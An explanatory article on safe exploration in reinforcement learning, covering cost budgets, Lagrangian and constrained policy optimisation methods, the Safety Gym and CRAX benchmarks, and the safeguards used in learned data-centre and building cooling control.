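# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: from fixed limits to learned predictions

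## What exploration is and when it is unsafe

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without its errors doing serious damage. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and observing how much reward each action brings. The agent has no list of correct actions, so it must find them by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Trying unfamiliar actions is called exploration, and some of these actions may wreck the machine or injure someone nearby.

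Most of the early successes of reinforcement learning came in games and simulators, where an agent that crashed could simply be restarted. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei anticipated a shift towards training in the real world, because good simulators do not exist for every task and tasks that involve people are especially hard to simulate. Researchers have proposed many ways to restrict what an agent tries in the real world, including penalties, fixed operating limits, filters that block an action before it happens, human overseers, cautious backup controllers and learned models that predict where an action will lead. They describe all of these methods with the same few terms.

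### A robot on a loading dock

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a loading dock to reach its charger. The floor is divided into squares, and the robot's state is the square it stands on. Its actions are moves north, south, east or west. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the charger gives +20. An episode is one run, which ends when the robot reaches the charger or has made a hundred moves. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so a robot that reaches the charger on its tenth move has a return of 10. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

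Researchers often multiply a reward that comes *t* steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The states, actions, rewards, and the probability with which each action leads from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot usually does not know those probabilities at first.

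If the robot has found a route of fourteen moves and always repeats the best route it knows, it will never discover the one that takes ten. The crudest solution is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the robot picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that looks best. Another is to build randomness into the policy, which gives every action some probability or, for a continuous control such as motor speed, adds noise to the chosen value. Training algorithms often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions, to stop the policy from settling on one action too early.

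A more purposeful agent seeks out what it does not know. As *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes it, the R-MAX algorithm adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every move that the agent does not yet know well enough. This is optimism in the technical sense of judging an unknown by the best value that the data still allow. It makes learning efficient, but it also sends the robot straight towards the unfamiliar parts of the dock, including the drop on the south side.

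Plain random exploration is dangerous for a robot on the strip along that south edge, where one of its four actions takes it over. If ε is 0.1, a tenth of its actions are random and a quarter of those are fatal, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% a step. The chance of surviving 100 steps there is 0.975^100, or about 8%. These odds hold even if the robot already knows that south is deadly and never chooses it on purpose, because random actions don't depend on what it knows. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

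Lowering ε reduces the risk only by making the robot explore less. For a 99% chance of surviving the same 100 steps, the risk per step has to fall to about 0.01%, which requires an ε of 0.0004, or one random action in 2,500. At that rate, the robot has nearly stopped exploring. To explore more without adding risk, it needs a way to tell the fatal action from the three harmless ones before trying it.

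### Cost budgets and stricter limits

A designer can write the danger into the reward, say −100 for a fall, and let the robot weigh it against everything else. Choosing the size of such a penalty is awkward, though, and many researchers prefer to keep harm in a separate account. The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds to the ordinary kind a cost *c*, a number that records unsafe events, and a limit *d*. In the usual form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, take as their standard problem, the agent must

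maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the ways an episode might go under the policy, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step *t*. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

The limit here is a budget on average cost. Suppose each bump into a rack has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and the budget is one bump per episode. A policy that has no bumps in nine episodes and ten in the tenth is within budget. An average limit may be fine for scuffed paint, but for falls off the dock it is acceptable only if the budget is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so even one fall would then push the average over budget.

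A state-wise constraint requires the cost c(s_t, a_t) to stay at or below the limit d at every step *t*, with certainty. Examples from Kushwaha and colleagues include the torque on a robot arm, the distance a self-driving car keeps from obstacles, and the altitude corridor of a drone. Exceeding the torque limit even once can ruin the arm's hardware. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field into seven formulations. One of them limits only the *expected* cost at each step, so a car could satisfy it and still occasionally hit something.

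Safety often can't be guaranteed with certainty. A natural alternative is to require that, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, no violation happens at any point during learning. Because this requirement covers every episode, the risk in each one must be very small. If a robot has a 1% risk of falling in each episode, its chance of completing 1,000 independent episodes without a fall is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To raise that chance to 95%, the robot must keep the risk per episode to no more than about 1 in 20,000.

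These demands are related because the probability of visiting an unsafe state at least once can never exceed the expected number of such visits. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a hard problem about probabilities with an easier one about averages. Holding the average to 0.01 unsafe visits per episode therefore holds the risk per episode to 1% or less. This limit can be stricter than necessary, because an episode with ten unsafe visits adds ten times as much to the average as an episode with one, although both count as a single failure.

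### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

None of the formulas above specifies when the limit must hold. It may apply to every action the agent takes from its first day, or only to the policy it ends up with. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), has an example where this difference matters. An agent walks across a grid beside a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, and a fall earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. One algorithm, Q-learning, rates each action as though the agent will act perfectly from then on, and it learns the shortest path, along the edge. Another, Sarsa, takes the agent's own random moves into account, and it learns a detour further from the cliff. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning's path would be better if the agent followed it without random moves, but the agent gets worse results during learning because it keeps falling off.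 If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms end up with the short path, so inspecting only the finished policies would reveal no difference between them.

Proofs of safety during training are common for some kinds of safety constraint and rare for others. Wachi and colleagues list which algorithms have a proof of safety during training and which have one only for the policy after learning has converged. Of the eighteen listed algorithms that learn by acting under an expected cost budget, one has a guarantee during training, and most have no proof of either kind. Of the eight listed for a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step, seven have a guarantee during training. Such a guarantee requires some prior knowledge, since an agent that knows nothing cannot tell a harmless first move from a fatal one. The assumptions each method makes before learning begins therefore matter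 a good deal.

Researchers disagree about how to define exploration. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the Alignment Forum post *Exploring safe exploration* that it makes little sense to describe the field, as people usually do, as keeping an agent from accidental mistakes. He instead used a distinction from his colleague Rohin Shah between exploration within an episode and exploration across episodes. Within an episode, a policy explores to find out which situation it is in. For example, the dock robot tests a patch of floor to learn whether it is wet today, because knowing helps it score in the same run. Across episodes, the training algorithm adds exploration, such as random actions and entropy bonuses, so that later runs go better, often making the current one go worse. Hubinger described safe exploration research as trying to make exploration across episodes less harmful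 to reward. Aray, a commenter who had worked on OpenAI's Safety Gym tests, replied that episode boundaries are "weak and permeable" and will probably become obsolete, since people learn without them, and that the two kinds of exploration will then merge. Hubinger agreed and conceded that he had perhaps pressed the distinction too hard. Shah thought it would survive as the difference between exploration that the training process rewards and exploration that it does not. He also defended the older description for present systems, because an engineer training a self-driving car knows what a collision is.

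### Traps and the way back

In the textbook's cliff world, an agent that falls loses 100 points and starts again, but a real robot that falls off a dock can't start again. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover. Much of the theory of exploration excludes traps by assuming ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Moldovan and Abbeel put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Under this assumption, algorithms that try everything often enough have strong guarantees. In a world with traps, trying everything destroys the agent, as theorists have also proved in general terms. Moldovan and Abbeel complained that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, though it rarely holds in practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot pick itself up after a crash.

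The right replacement for the assumption depends on the application. In a workshop paper with the same title a year earlier, Moldovan and Abbeel distinguished three meanings of safe exploration. The agent may have to remain able to return to where it started, like a crawling robot that searches earthquake rubble and must not get stuck. It may have to keep its expected reward above a minimum, like a chemical plant that tests new settings while its revenue still has to cover expenses. Or it may have to stay within a set of states that an expert has specified, such as the ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut off.

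They tested the first meaning in a small grid world where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but cannot climb more than one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. An R-MAX explorer got trapped in a low region. The safe explorer made a move only if the heights it had already seen guaranteed a way back, and it uncovered everything it could reach under this rule. It could accept a move it had earlier refused once it had seen more of the map. The results are a few illustrated runs without statistics, but they show how the method works.

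The 2012 paper turns the ability to return into a definition. Let the agent explore and call it back at a random moment. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that brings it home with probability at least δ. (This δ is the chance of success, so here a designer wants it large.) The average runs over chance events and also over the agent's uncertainty about how the world works, which gives rise to some subtle cases:

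- It isn't enough that a way back exists; the agent has to know it. If the robot rolls down to a lower level from which either the left ramp or the right ramp leads up, and a wrong choice is final, it may be certain that a route home exists and still have only an even chance of taking it.
- Planning with an averaged model can hide a trap. Suppose a ramp either always works or never works, with equal odds. The averaged model gives each attempt a 50% chance, so enough attempts are bound to succeed. In reality the robot is stuck for good in one case out of two.
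- A list of permitted states and actions can fail too, because risk builds up with repetition. Crossing a slippery plate once may be acceptable where crossing it a thousand times is not.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their explorer is still δ-safe, but it may miss places it could have visited safely.

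Ray and colleagues objected to two of the three meanings. Requiring reversibility rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones, so a robot whose job is to saw planks could never start. They accept reversibility only as a rule of thumb for some robots. They also argue that setting a minimum reward confuses doing the task well with doing it safely. A chemical plant, for example, might stay profitable while leaking. Both objections are fair, and they favour the remaining approach, in which people state explicitly what counts as unsafe, though this requires someone who is able to do so.

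### Changing the goal or changing the trials

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. Changing the objective can mean ranking policies by their worst outcome instead of their average. In an example they take from Matthias Heger, two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310 (plus the same small term for each) and worst cases of 44 and 310. The first policy is better by one point on average, but the second ranks higher under the worst-case rule. Applied strictly, this rule can make an agent too cautious to act, and it proved extremely pessimistic in a test in a cliff world with random disturbances. Less strict versions subtract a measure of risk from the return or impose a constraint of the kind described above.

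Methods that change the exploration process keep the objective the same but alter which actions the agent tries. They either draw on outside knowledge, such as initial training, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or use a measure of risk to guide the agent. García and Fernández acknowledge that this category overlaps with changing the objective, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. They classify Moldovan and Abbeel's method as changing the objective, even though its purpose is to restrict exploration.

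Even so, the division highlights when protection begins. An agent that starts with only a new objective and no knowledge of danger, as in ordinary training with penalties, has to receive a penalty before it can learn to avoid it. Aray mentions a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into one millions of times.

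## Penalties and cost budgets: the Safety Gym tests

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract points for each one. The dock robot has to fall before it can learn from such a penalty, and one fall may not be enough. Many algorithms for training neural-network policies collect a batch of episodes, use it to adjust the policy and then discard the batch. If later batches include no falls, they contain no evidence that falling is bad, and the policy can drift back towards the edge. Ray and colleagues concluded that standard agents with neither a memory of old data nor a model of the world "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

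### Choosing the size of the penalty

Suppose a shortcut along the south edge saves the robot four moves, worth one point each, but carries a 5% risk of a fall. If the penalty for a fall is 50 points, the robot loses an average of 2.5 points to falls by taking the shortcut but saves 4, so a robot that maximises its expected return takes it. The detour is better only when the penalty exceeds 80.

Making the penalty very large causes trouble early in training, when the robot still moves almost at random. Suppose half of its early episodes include a fall and it hardly ever finds the charger. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot loses at least 500 points an episode on average by wandering, but only 100 by shuffling back and forth in a safe corner for all hundred moves. It therefore learns to stay in the corner and never finds the charger.

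In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) ran into both problems on a single task. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside an area narrower than that circle. They subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward. With a multiplier of 1, the robot ran the circle and built up very large costs, but with a multiplier of 5, it avoided costs and never learned to earn any reward.

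A weight that suits one task may also fail on the next. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated safety tests, used a weight of 1 throughout, with a budget of 25 per episode. A simple rolling robot finished training with an average cost of 10 when it had to reach goals, and 151 when it had to push a block. A designer can calculate a sufficient penalty in advance under some assumptions about how soon danger becomes unavoidable, but otherwise the only way to check a weight is to train with it.

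Ending the episode at the first violation avoids having to choose a penalty size, but it deters the agent only if continuing would earn more reward than stopping. The robot on the dock loses a point for every move. If it falls on its tenth move it scores −10, while if it wanders for all hundred moves without finding the charger it scores −100, so it could learn to jump off early. Several of the walking tasks in CRAX avoid this by giving the robot a bonus for each step it stays upright. A fall forfeits the remaining bonuses, which act as the penalty, but there are fewer left to lose as the episode goes on, so a fall two steps before the end has almost no effect on the score.

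### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Designers often have a better idea of how much harm they can tolerate than of which penalty will produce it. The Lagrangian method lets them state the budget and leaves the penalty to the algorithm. Write J_r for the average return, J_c for the average cost per episode and d for the budget. The agent maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost in points of reward. It can't be negative. Training repeats two steps:

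1. Run a batch of episodes and adjust the policy to increase this expression, with λ held fixed.
2. Measure the average cost and change λ by a step size α times the excess over the budget, so that the new λ is λ + α(J_c − d), or zero if that is negative.

With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 60 and a step size of 0.01, the penalty weight λ rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If λ started at zero, the first batch carried no penalty, and the next loses 0.35 points of reward per unit of cost. If that batch has a cost of 45, λ rises by another 0.20, to 0.55. It keeps rising while cost exceeds 25 and falls when cost is below 25. An agent that gains reward from violations will therefore tend to use its whole budget.

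This rule responds late because λ is a running total of past excesses. When cost has just come back down to 25, λ is at its peak and continues to push cost down. λ starts to fall only once cost is below budget, and it may then fall far enough to let cost shoot up again. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar delay in their four-legged robot. Cost stayed close to the limit until around the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and cost spiked because λ could not rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 in simpler tasks prevented violations but could greatly reduce the agent's reward.

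In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the rule to an integral controller, a type known for its lag. PID Lagrangian methods, a refinement from 2020, also respond to the current excess over the budget and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues' version adds a running estimate of other disturbances to the cost. It also starts with a target near the agent's initial cost and gradually tightens it towards the budget, so it allows some early violations by design.

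Sometimes λ never settles. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the best saved version of a Lagrangian agent controlling a pendulum had a hard-violation rate of 8%, but by the end of training the rate was 43% and varied greatly between runs.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy produced during training, including the last, to stay within the budget. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), uses data from the current policy to estimate how a slightly different policy would change the reward and the cost. It then chooses the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, provided that the estimated cost is within budget and the action probabilities stay close to those of the current policy. They must stay close because data from the current policy are a poor guide to one that behaves very differently. A number δ sets how large the average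 difference may be. CPO recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update, so the weight doesn't lag as a running total can.

Achiam and colleagues proved that after such an update

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where J_c is now the discounted cost, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action instead of the old one. The second term is the possible overshoot. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it comes to about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the theorem allows a cost 140 above the limit, yet an agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step for ever would reach a discounted total of only 100. At settings like these, the guarantee rules out nothing.

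The practical algorithm is looser still, because it uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, estimated from a limited sample. It can exceed the cost limit and have no acceptable update available, in which case it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so single episodes can go far above it. In Achiam and colleagues' own tests, CPO still kept cost near the limit more consistently than the Lagrangian method did.

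### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of harder tests. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. It must avoid dangerous patches of floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. The three robots, three objectives and two densities of hazards combine to make eighteen constrained tasks.

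In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and the budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, so a robot that exactly met the budget throughout training would still have unsafe interactions on 250,000 steps.

They compared PPO and TRPO, two standard training algorithms that ignore cost, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. These are the averages over all eighteen tasks, as multiples of PPO's result:

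| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above budget | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost, but also most of the return. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero, although PPO without constraints learned to control the same robot. CPO earned a much higher return but stayed over budget on virtually every task, contrary to the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors and harder tasks. They had also left out the learned estimate of danger, so they did not test quite the same method. Each result comes from three training runs per task, with settings tuned by hand. Achiam, who had worked on both projects,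 describes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) how Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and led to work on PID Lagrangian methods instead.

### Newer tests

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the successor to Safety Gym that most researchers now use. Besides navigation, it includes tasks in which a robot must move without breaking a speed limit. CRAX adapts some of these tasks, mostly in harder forms, and its peak speed is 25 to 180 times as fast. This speed allowed Tomilin and colleagues to train each method ten times, for 500 million steps each time, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

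PPO-Lagrangian finished within budget in 96% of these 24 cases but had the highest reward among safe policies in only two. P3O, which increases a penalty weight while the agent is over budget, had the highest safe reward in eight and finished within budget in 71%. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can change the policy, had the highest safe reward in six and finished within budget in 83%. Tuning also mattered a great deal. Reducing PPO's limit on the size of each update raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward for pushing a block from 25 to 81 and hardly changed the cost. Some of the low returns in older comparisons may therefore come from poor settings rather than from the constraint. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods Tomilin and colleagues tried, even those without constraints, learned a useful policy from camera images.

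### Violations that the final score leaves out

Many comparisons report only the return and cost of the finished policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out. Those figures can miss large violations during training. In a CRAX task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O finished with average costs of 12, 14 and 19, all within the budget of 25. All three had exceeded the budget earlier in training, and P3O's average overshoot across the whole run was larger than the budget. FOCOPS never exceeded the budget but barely learned the task, with a final reward of 228 against PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443.

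Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. With their budget of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode was within budget. They preferred this measure because it includes every unsafe event, but acknowledged that a long safe period can offset a bad start. Suppose a robot trains for 10,000 episodes, with a cost of 100 in each of the first 2,000 and 5 in each of the rest. Its cost rate is 0.024, which is within the limit, even though a fifth of its episodes had a cost of four times the budget.

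Tomilin and colleagues' measure, cumulative violation, averages only the excess above the budget and divides it by the budget. For this robot it is (2,000 × 75) / (10,000 × 25) = 0.6. Later safe episodes can't cancel the early excess, but the measure doesn't count harm within the budget.

A third measure is the violation rate, the share of time that cost is over the limit. Zhang and colleagues measured it during training on two navigation tasks. With PPO and the ordinary Lagrangian rule, it was 68% on the first and 81% on the second, and their rule reduced it to 42% and 47%. The improvement was much smaller with some other training algorithms. With TRPO on the first task, their rule still had a violation rate of 29%, although the average cost during training was only about 20.

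The violation rate doesn't measure how severe the violations are. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests trained PPO-Lagrangian policies driving a simulated car. They went over budget in 20.8% of episodes, and in 13.2% of all episodes the cost was more than four times the budget, so most of the violations were severe.

The ranking of two agents can also depend on whether we compare how often they exceed the cost budget or by how much. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent controlling a simulated runner went over budget in 15.8% of episodes, by about 13 each time. Another went over in 12.3% of episodes, by about 20 each time. The first agent does less excess damage overall if the cost stands for wear on the machine, but the second is the better choice if every episode over budget means stopping the robot for an inspection.

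## Fixed operating limits: data-centre cooling

An agent trained with penalties or cost budgets learns which actions are harmful by causing some harm. If engineers already know which settings are dangerous, they can forbid them before training starts. Google did this when it used learned controllers to cool its data centres.

A data centre houses thousands of servers, and overheating can slow or damage them. Fans and chilled water carry the heat away. The usual controllers are simple and rather cautious, so a learning agent can save energy by running the room closer to its temperature limit, which leaves less margin for error.

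### Random exploration within a fixed range

Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe an agent that learned to cool a large working server floor with little prior knowledge. The floor had dozens of air handling units, which pass hot air over chilled water and blow it back towards the servers. Each unit had two controls, its fan speed and the opening of its water valve. Every 30 seconds during exploration, the agent moved each control by a random amount:

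u_new = u_old + v, with v drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ.

If u_new fell outside a fixed range, the agent used the nearest end of the range. Lazic and colleagues based the range on past records. They suggest that engineers without records start with a narrow range and widen it gradually. The cap Δ protected the fans and valves, because large jumps may wear them out.

After three hours of random changes, the agent had a linear model of how each fan and valve affected the temperature and air pressure nearby. From then on, at each step it looked for the sequence of settings with the best predicted result, applied the first setting and planned again from the new readings.

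The random changes produced more useful data than the alternatives. A second model learned from a week of the ordinary controllers' records, 56 times as much data, but its controller cost about 7% more to run when conditions were near their targets. The ordinary controllers had kept everything so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of changing a setting. A third model learned from three hours in which the agent always took the action that looked best, and its controller cost 27% more.

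Cooling the floor also cost about 6% less with the agent than with the ordinary controllers when both had the same kind of temperature target, and about 9% less when the agent directly regulated the air reaching the servers. Each figure comes from about a day of operation. The ordinary controllers cost less when the chilled water was coldest and the servers had less work.

### How permitted settings can overheat a room

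The range and the cap restrict the fans and valves, but the harm comes from the temperature of the air around the servers. The random walk does not depend on that temperature.

Suppose a server room is at 25 °C and must stay at or below 27 °C. With the servers busy, a fan speed of 70% keeps the temperature steady. Every ten points below 70% warm the room by 0.2 °C a minute, and every ten points above cool it by the same amount. The agent may set the fan anywhere from 40% to 100% and change it by up to ten points a minute. It could do this:

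| Minute | Fan speed | Temperature at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25.2 °C |
| 2 | 50% | 25.6 °C |
| 3 | 40% | 26.2 °C |
| 4 | 40% | 26.8 °C |
| 5 | 40% | 27.4 °C |

The room overheats even though every setting and every change is within the limits. If the agent is equally likely to lower the fan speed by ten points, leave it alone or raise it by ten points, it follows this exact path about 1.6% of the times it starts from 70%. Lazic and colleagues adjusted each unit independently, which makes it less likely that all the fans in one area slow down together, but doesn't rule it out.

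A narrower range with a minimum of 70% would prevent the room from overheating at this load. But the agent could never discover that 40% is enough at night, and 70% might be too low on a busier day. A fixed range must suit the worst conditions its designer expects, so it wastes energy in milder ones.

The cap on change blocks sudden jumps but also slows the recovery. After the fourth minute the room is at 26.8 °C, which is still allowed, but a violation is already unavoidable because the fan can rise only to 50% in the next minute. The temperature then reaches 27.2 °C. Suppose there is also an emergency stop that turns the fan up once the room passes 26.5 °C. It triggers at the end of the fourth minute, and if it is subject to the same cap, the room stays above the 27 °C limit for about four minutes. A threshold of 26 °C would trigger the stop a minute earlier and keep the room below the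 limit throughout. To choose the right threshold, an engineer has to know how fast the room heats up and how fast the fan can respond.

### Checking each action before it reaches the plant

Google's first learned system for cooling whole data centres only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40% of the cooling energy. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so Google let a newer system control the cooling directly.

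*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new system. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards any action in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints the operators wrote. It sends the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against separate constraints. If a violation occurs anyway, the plant switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time and return the plant to its ordinary rules.

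Google deliberately kept this system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduces the savings. Even so, the efficiency improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. These are Google's own figures, and it did not run the ordinary controller at the same time for comparison. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the system broke a constraint or handed back control.

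Luo, Paduraru and colleagues give a fuller account in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They worked with the building-management company Trane to adapt the approach to commercial buildings, and tested it at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data-centre system without clearer public evidence, although Luo and colleagues describe the two systems' algorithms as similar.

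The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Chilled-water targets, for example, had to lie between 40 and 52 °F, and at least one cooling tower had to be running. Every five minutes the agent chose twelve settings as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action constraints.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading would reach over the next 15 minutes.
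3. It rejected a combination if the average prediction for any reading, plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions, was over the limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5% of cases it explored instead, choosing at random with a preference for combinations that might save a lot of energy but about which the networks disagreed.

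The agent is therefore pessimistic about safety, judging each action by a bad but plausible outcome, and optimistic about energy when it explores. Suppose a water temperature must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6. The agent adds one standard deviation to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the total is 44.9 and the agent allows the action. If it is 0.6, the total is 45.2 and the agent rejects the action. This margin is modest, because if real temperatures followed a bell curve around the prediction with that spread, an action that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six.

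Rejecting low-confidence actions also fails when the networks are confident and wrong. Luo and colleagues found that their early models' predictions often depended only on the state of the plant, not on the proposed action. The historical data came from a controller that followed fixed rules, so many settings had rarely changed. Ten networks trained on such data can agree on the same wrong prediction, which then looks certain. The team wrote tests to detect this problem, such as checking whether predicted energy use changed correctly with the number of chillers running. They also chose the models' inputs by hand and eventually trained only on data collected while the agent was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the ordinary controller.

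### Long delays, missing rules and the handover

Some actions have effects that last much longer than the 15 minutes the networks could predict. To protect the chillers, the plant could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the agent would have had to predict whether the others could handle the load for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues instead made this decision with rules based on expert knowledge and past data. This deals with the kind of slow build-up that overheated the example room, but only because the engineers recognised the delay in advance.

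Forbidding an action outright gives the firmest guarantee in this system, because the agent can check its own settings exactly. But the guarantee covers only what somebody thought to write down. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to list them all. They also wrote rules that were too strict. Some combinations of rules left the agent with no permitted action, and the ordinary controller sometimes took actions forbidden to the agent. Trane and the researchers had to relax some of the constraints during the project.

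An action mask is a simpler kind of rule that removes options that don't apply in the current state. In cold weather, such a plant can cool its water without running the chillers' compressors, so some settings have no effect. The agent always proposed a full set of settings, and the plant applied only the relevant ones. This let a single agent work in both modes, but such a mask does not make the remaining settings safe.

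The ordinary controller was the fallback, and it took over automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or could not find a permitted action. Engineers on either side could also switch the agent off, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. An emergency stop like this limits how long a violation lasts, which suits a building that can be slightly too warm for a few minutes. It would not help a robot that has already driven off a loading dock. The stop also depends on working sensors, and Luo and colleagues found some that had drifted and others stuck on one reading.

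In each three-month test, the agent and the ordinary controller ran on alternate days. The researchers compared their energy use in similar weather and at similar cooling loads, excluding the first two hours after each handover. The agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex, with smaller savings when the weather was hot and demand was high. It broke the constraints on sensor readings about as often as the ordinary controller did. This comparison is much stronger evidence than one with past years, but the tests don't show which safeguards mattered, because three months was too short to test the system without each one.

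### Ranges that are safe under every plausible model

Instead of setting a range by hand, an agent can calculate one from what it has learned about the plant. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, start with one action that engineers know is safe to repeat. In a data centre, this could be running the fans and water at very high settings, which is expensive but keeps the air cool. They assume that the plant follows a linear rule,

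x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise,

where x stands for the sensor readings and u for the settings, and the agent does not know the numbers in A and B. It estimates them from data and calculates a margin of error ε that contains the true values with, say, 95% probability. It then looks for the largest distance δ such that no sequence of actions within δ of the safe one would break a limit under any model within the margin. The agent can explore freely inside this range. As it collects data, ε shrinks and the range grows.

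Suppose the agent in the example room knows that a fan speed of 70% keeps the temperature steady, and that each ten points below this warms the room by between 0.1 and 0.3 °C a minute. It wants to explore for 20 minutes, starting at 25 °C. In the worst case, the true rate is 0.3 °C and the fan stays at the bottom of its range the whole time. Running the fan 3.3 points below 70% would then warm the room by 20 × 0.3 × 0.33, or about 2 °C, so the safe range is roughly 67% to 73%. If more data show that the rate is exactly 0.2 °C, the range widens to between 65% and 75%. The range is still narrow because it has to be safe even if the agent never checks the temperature. An agent that does check could run the fan at 50% for a minute or two and then speed it up.

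Lu and colleagues also show why checking only the next step is not enough, even for an agent with a perfect model. In their example, a reading must stay below 1. A one-step check would allow an action that lowers the reading from 0.5 to 0.25, but the reading then rises to 1.125 whatever the agent does next. Their method avoids this by checking every step in the period.

This protection requires an accurate model. In a simulation based on one of Google's cooling units, the safe range shrank to the single known action once the model's error exceeded about 2%. Repeating one action teaches the agent little about the others, so the search needs a small range that engineers already know is safe. Collecting 20,000 data points would also take almost seven days on one unit, though a data centre could spread the work across many. The experiments considered only the average predicted path, so random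 noise could still push a reading over its limit. The calculation is also approximate and can miss the worst case. A year later, three of the same researchers worked on the live experiment, which used the simpler range based on past records.

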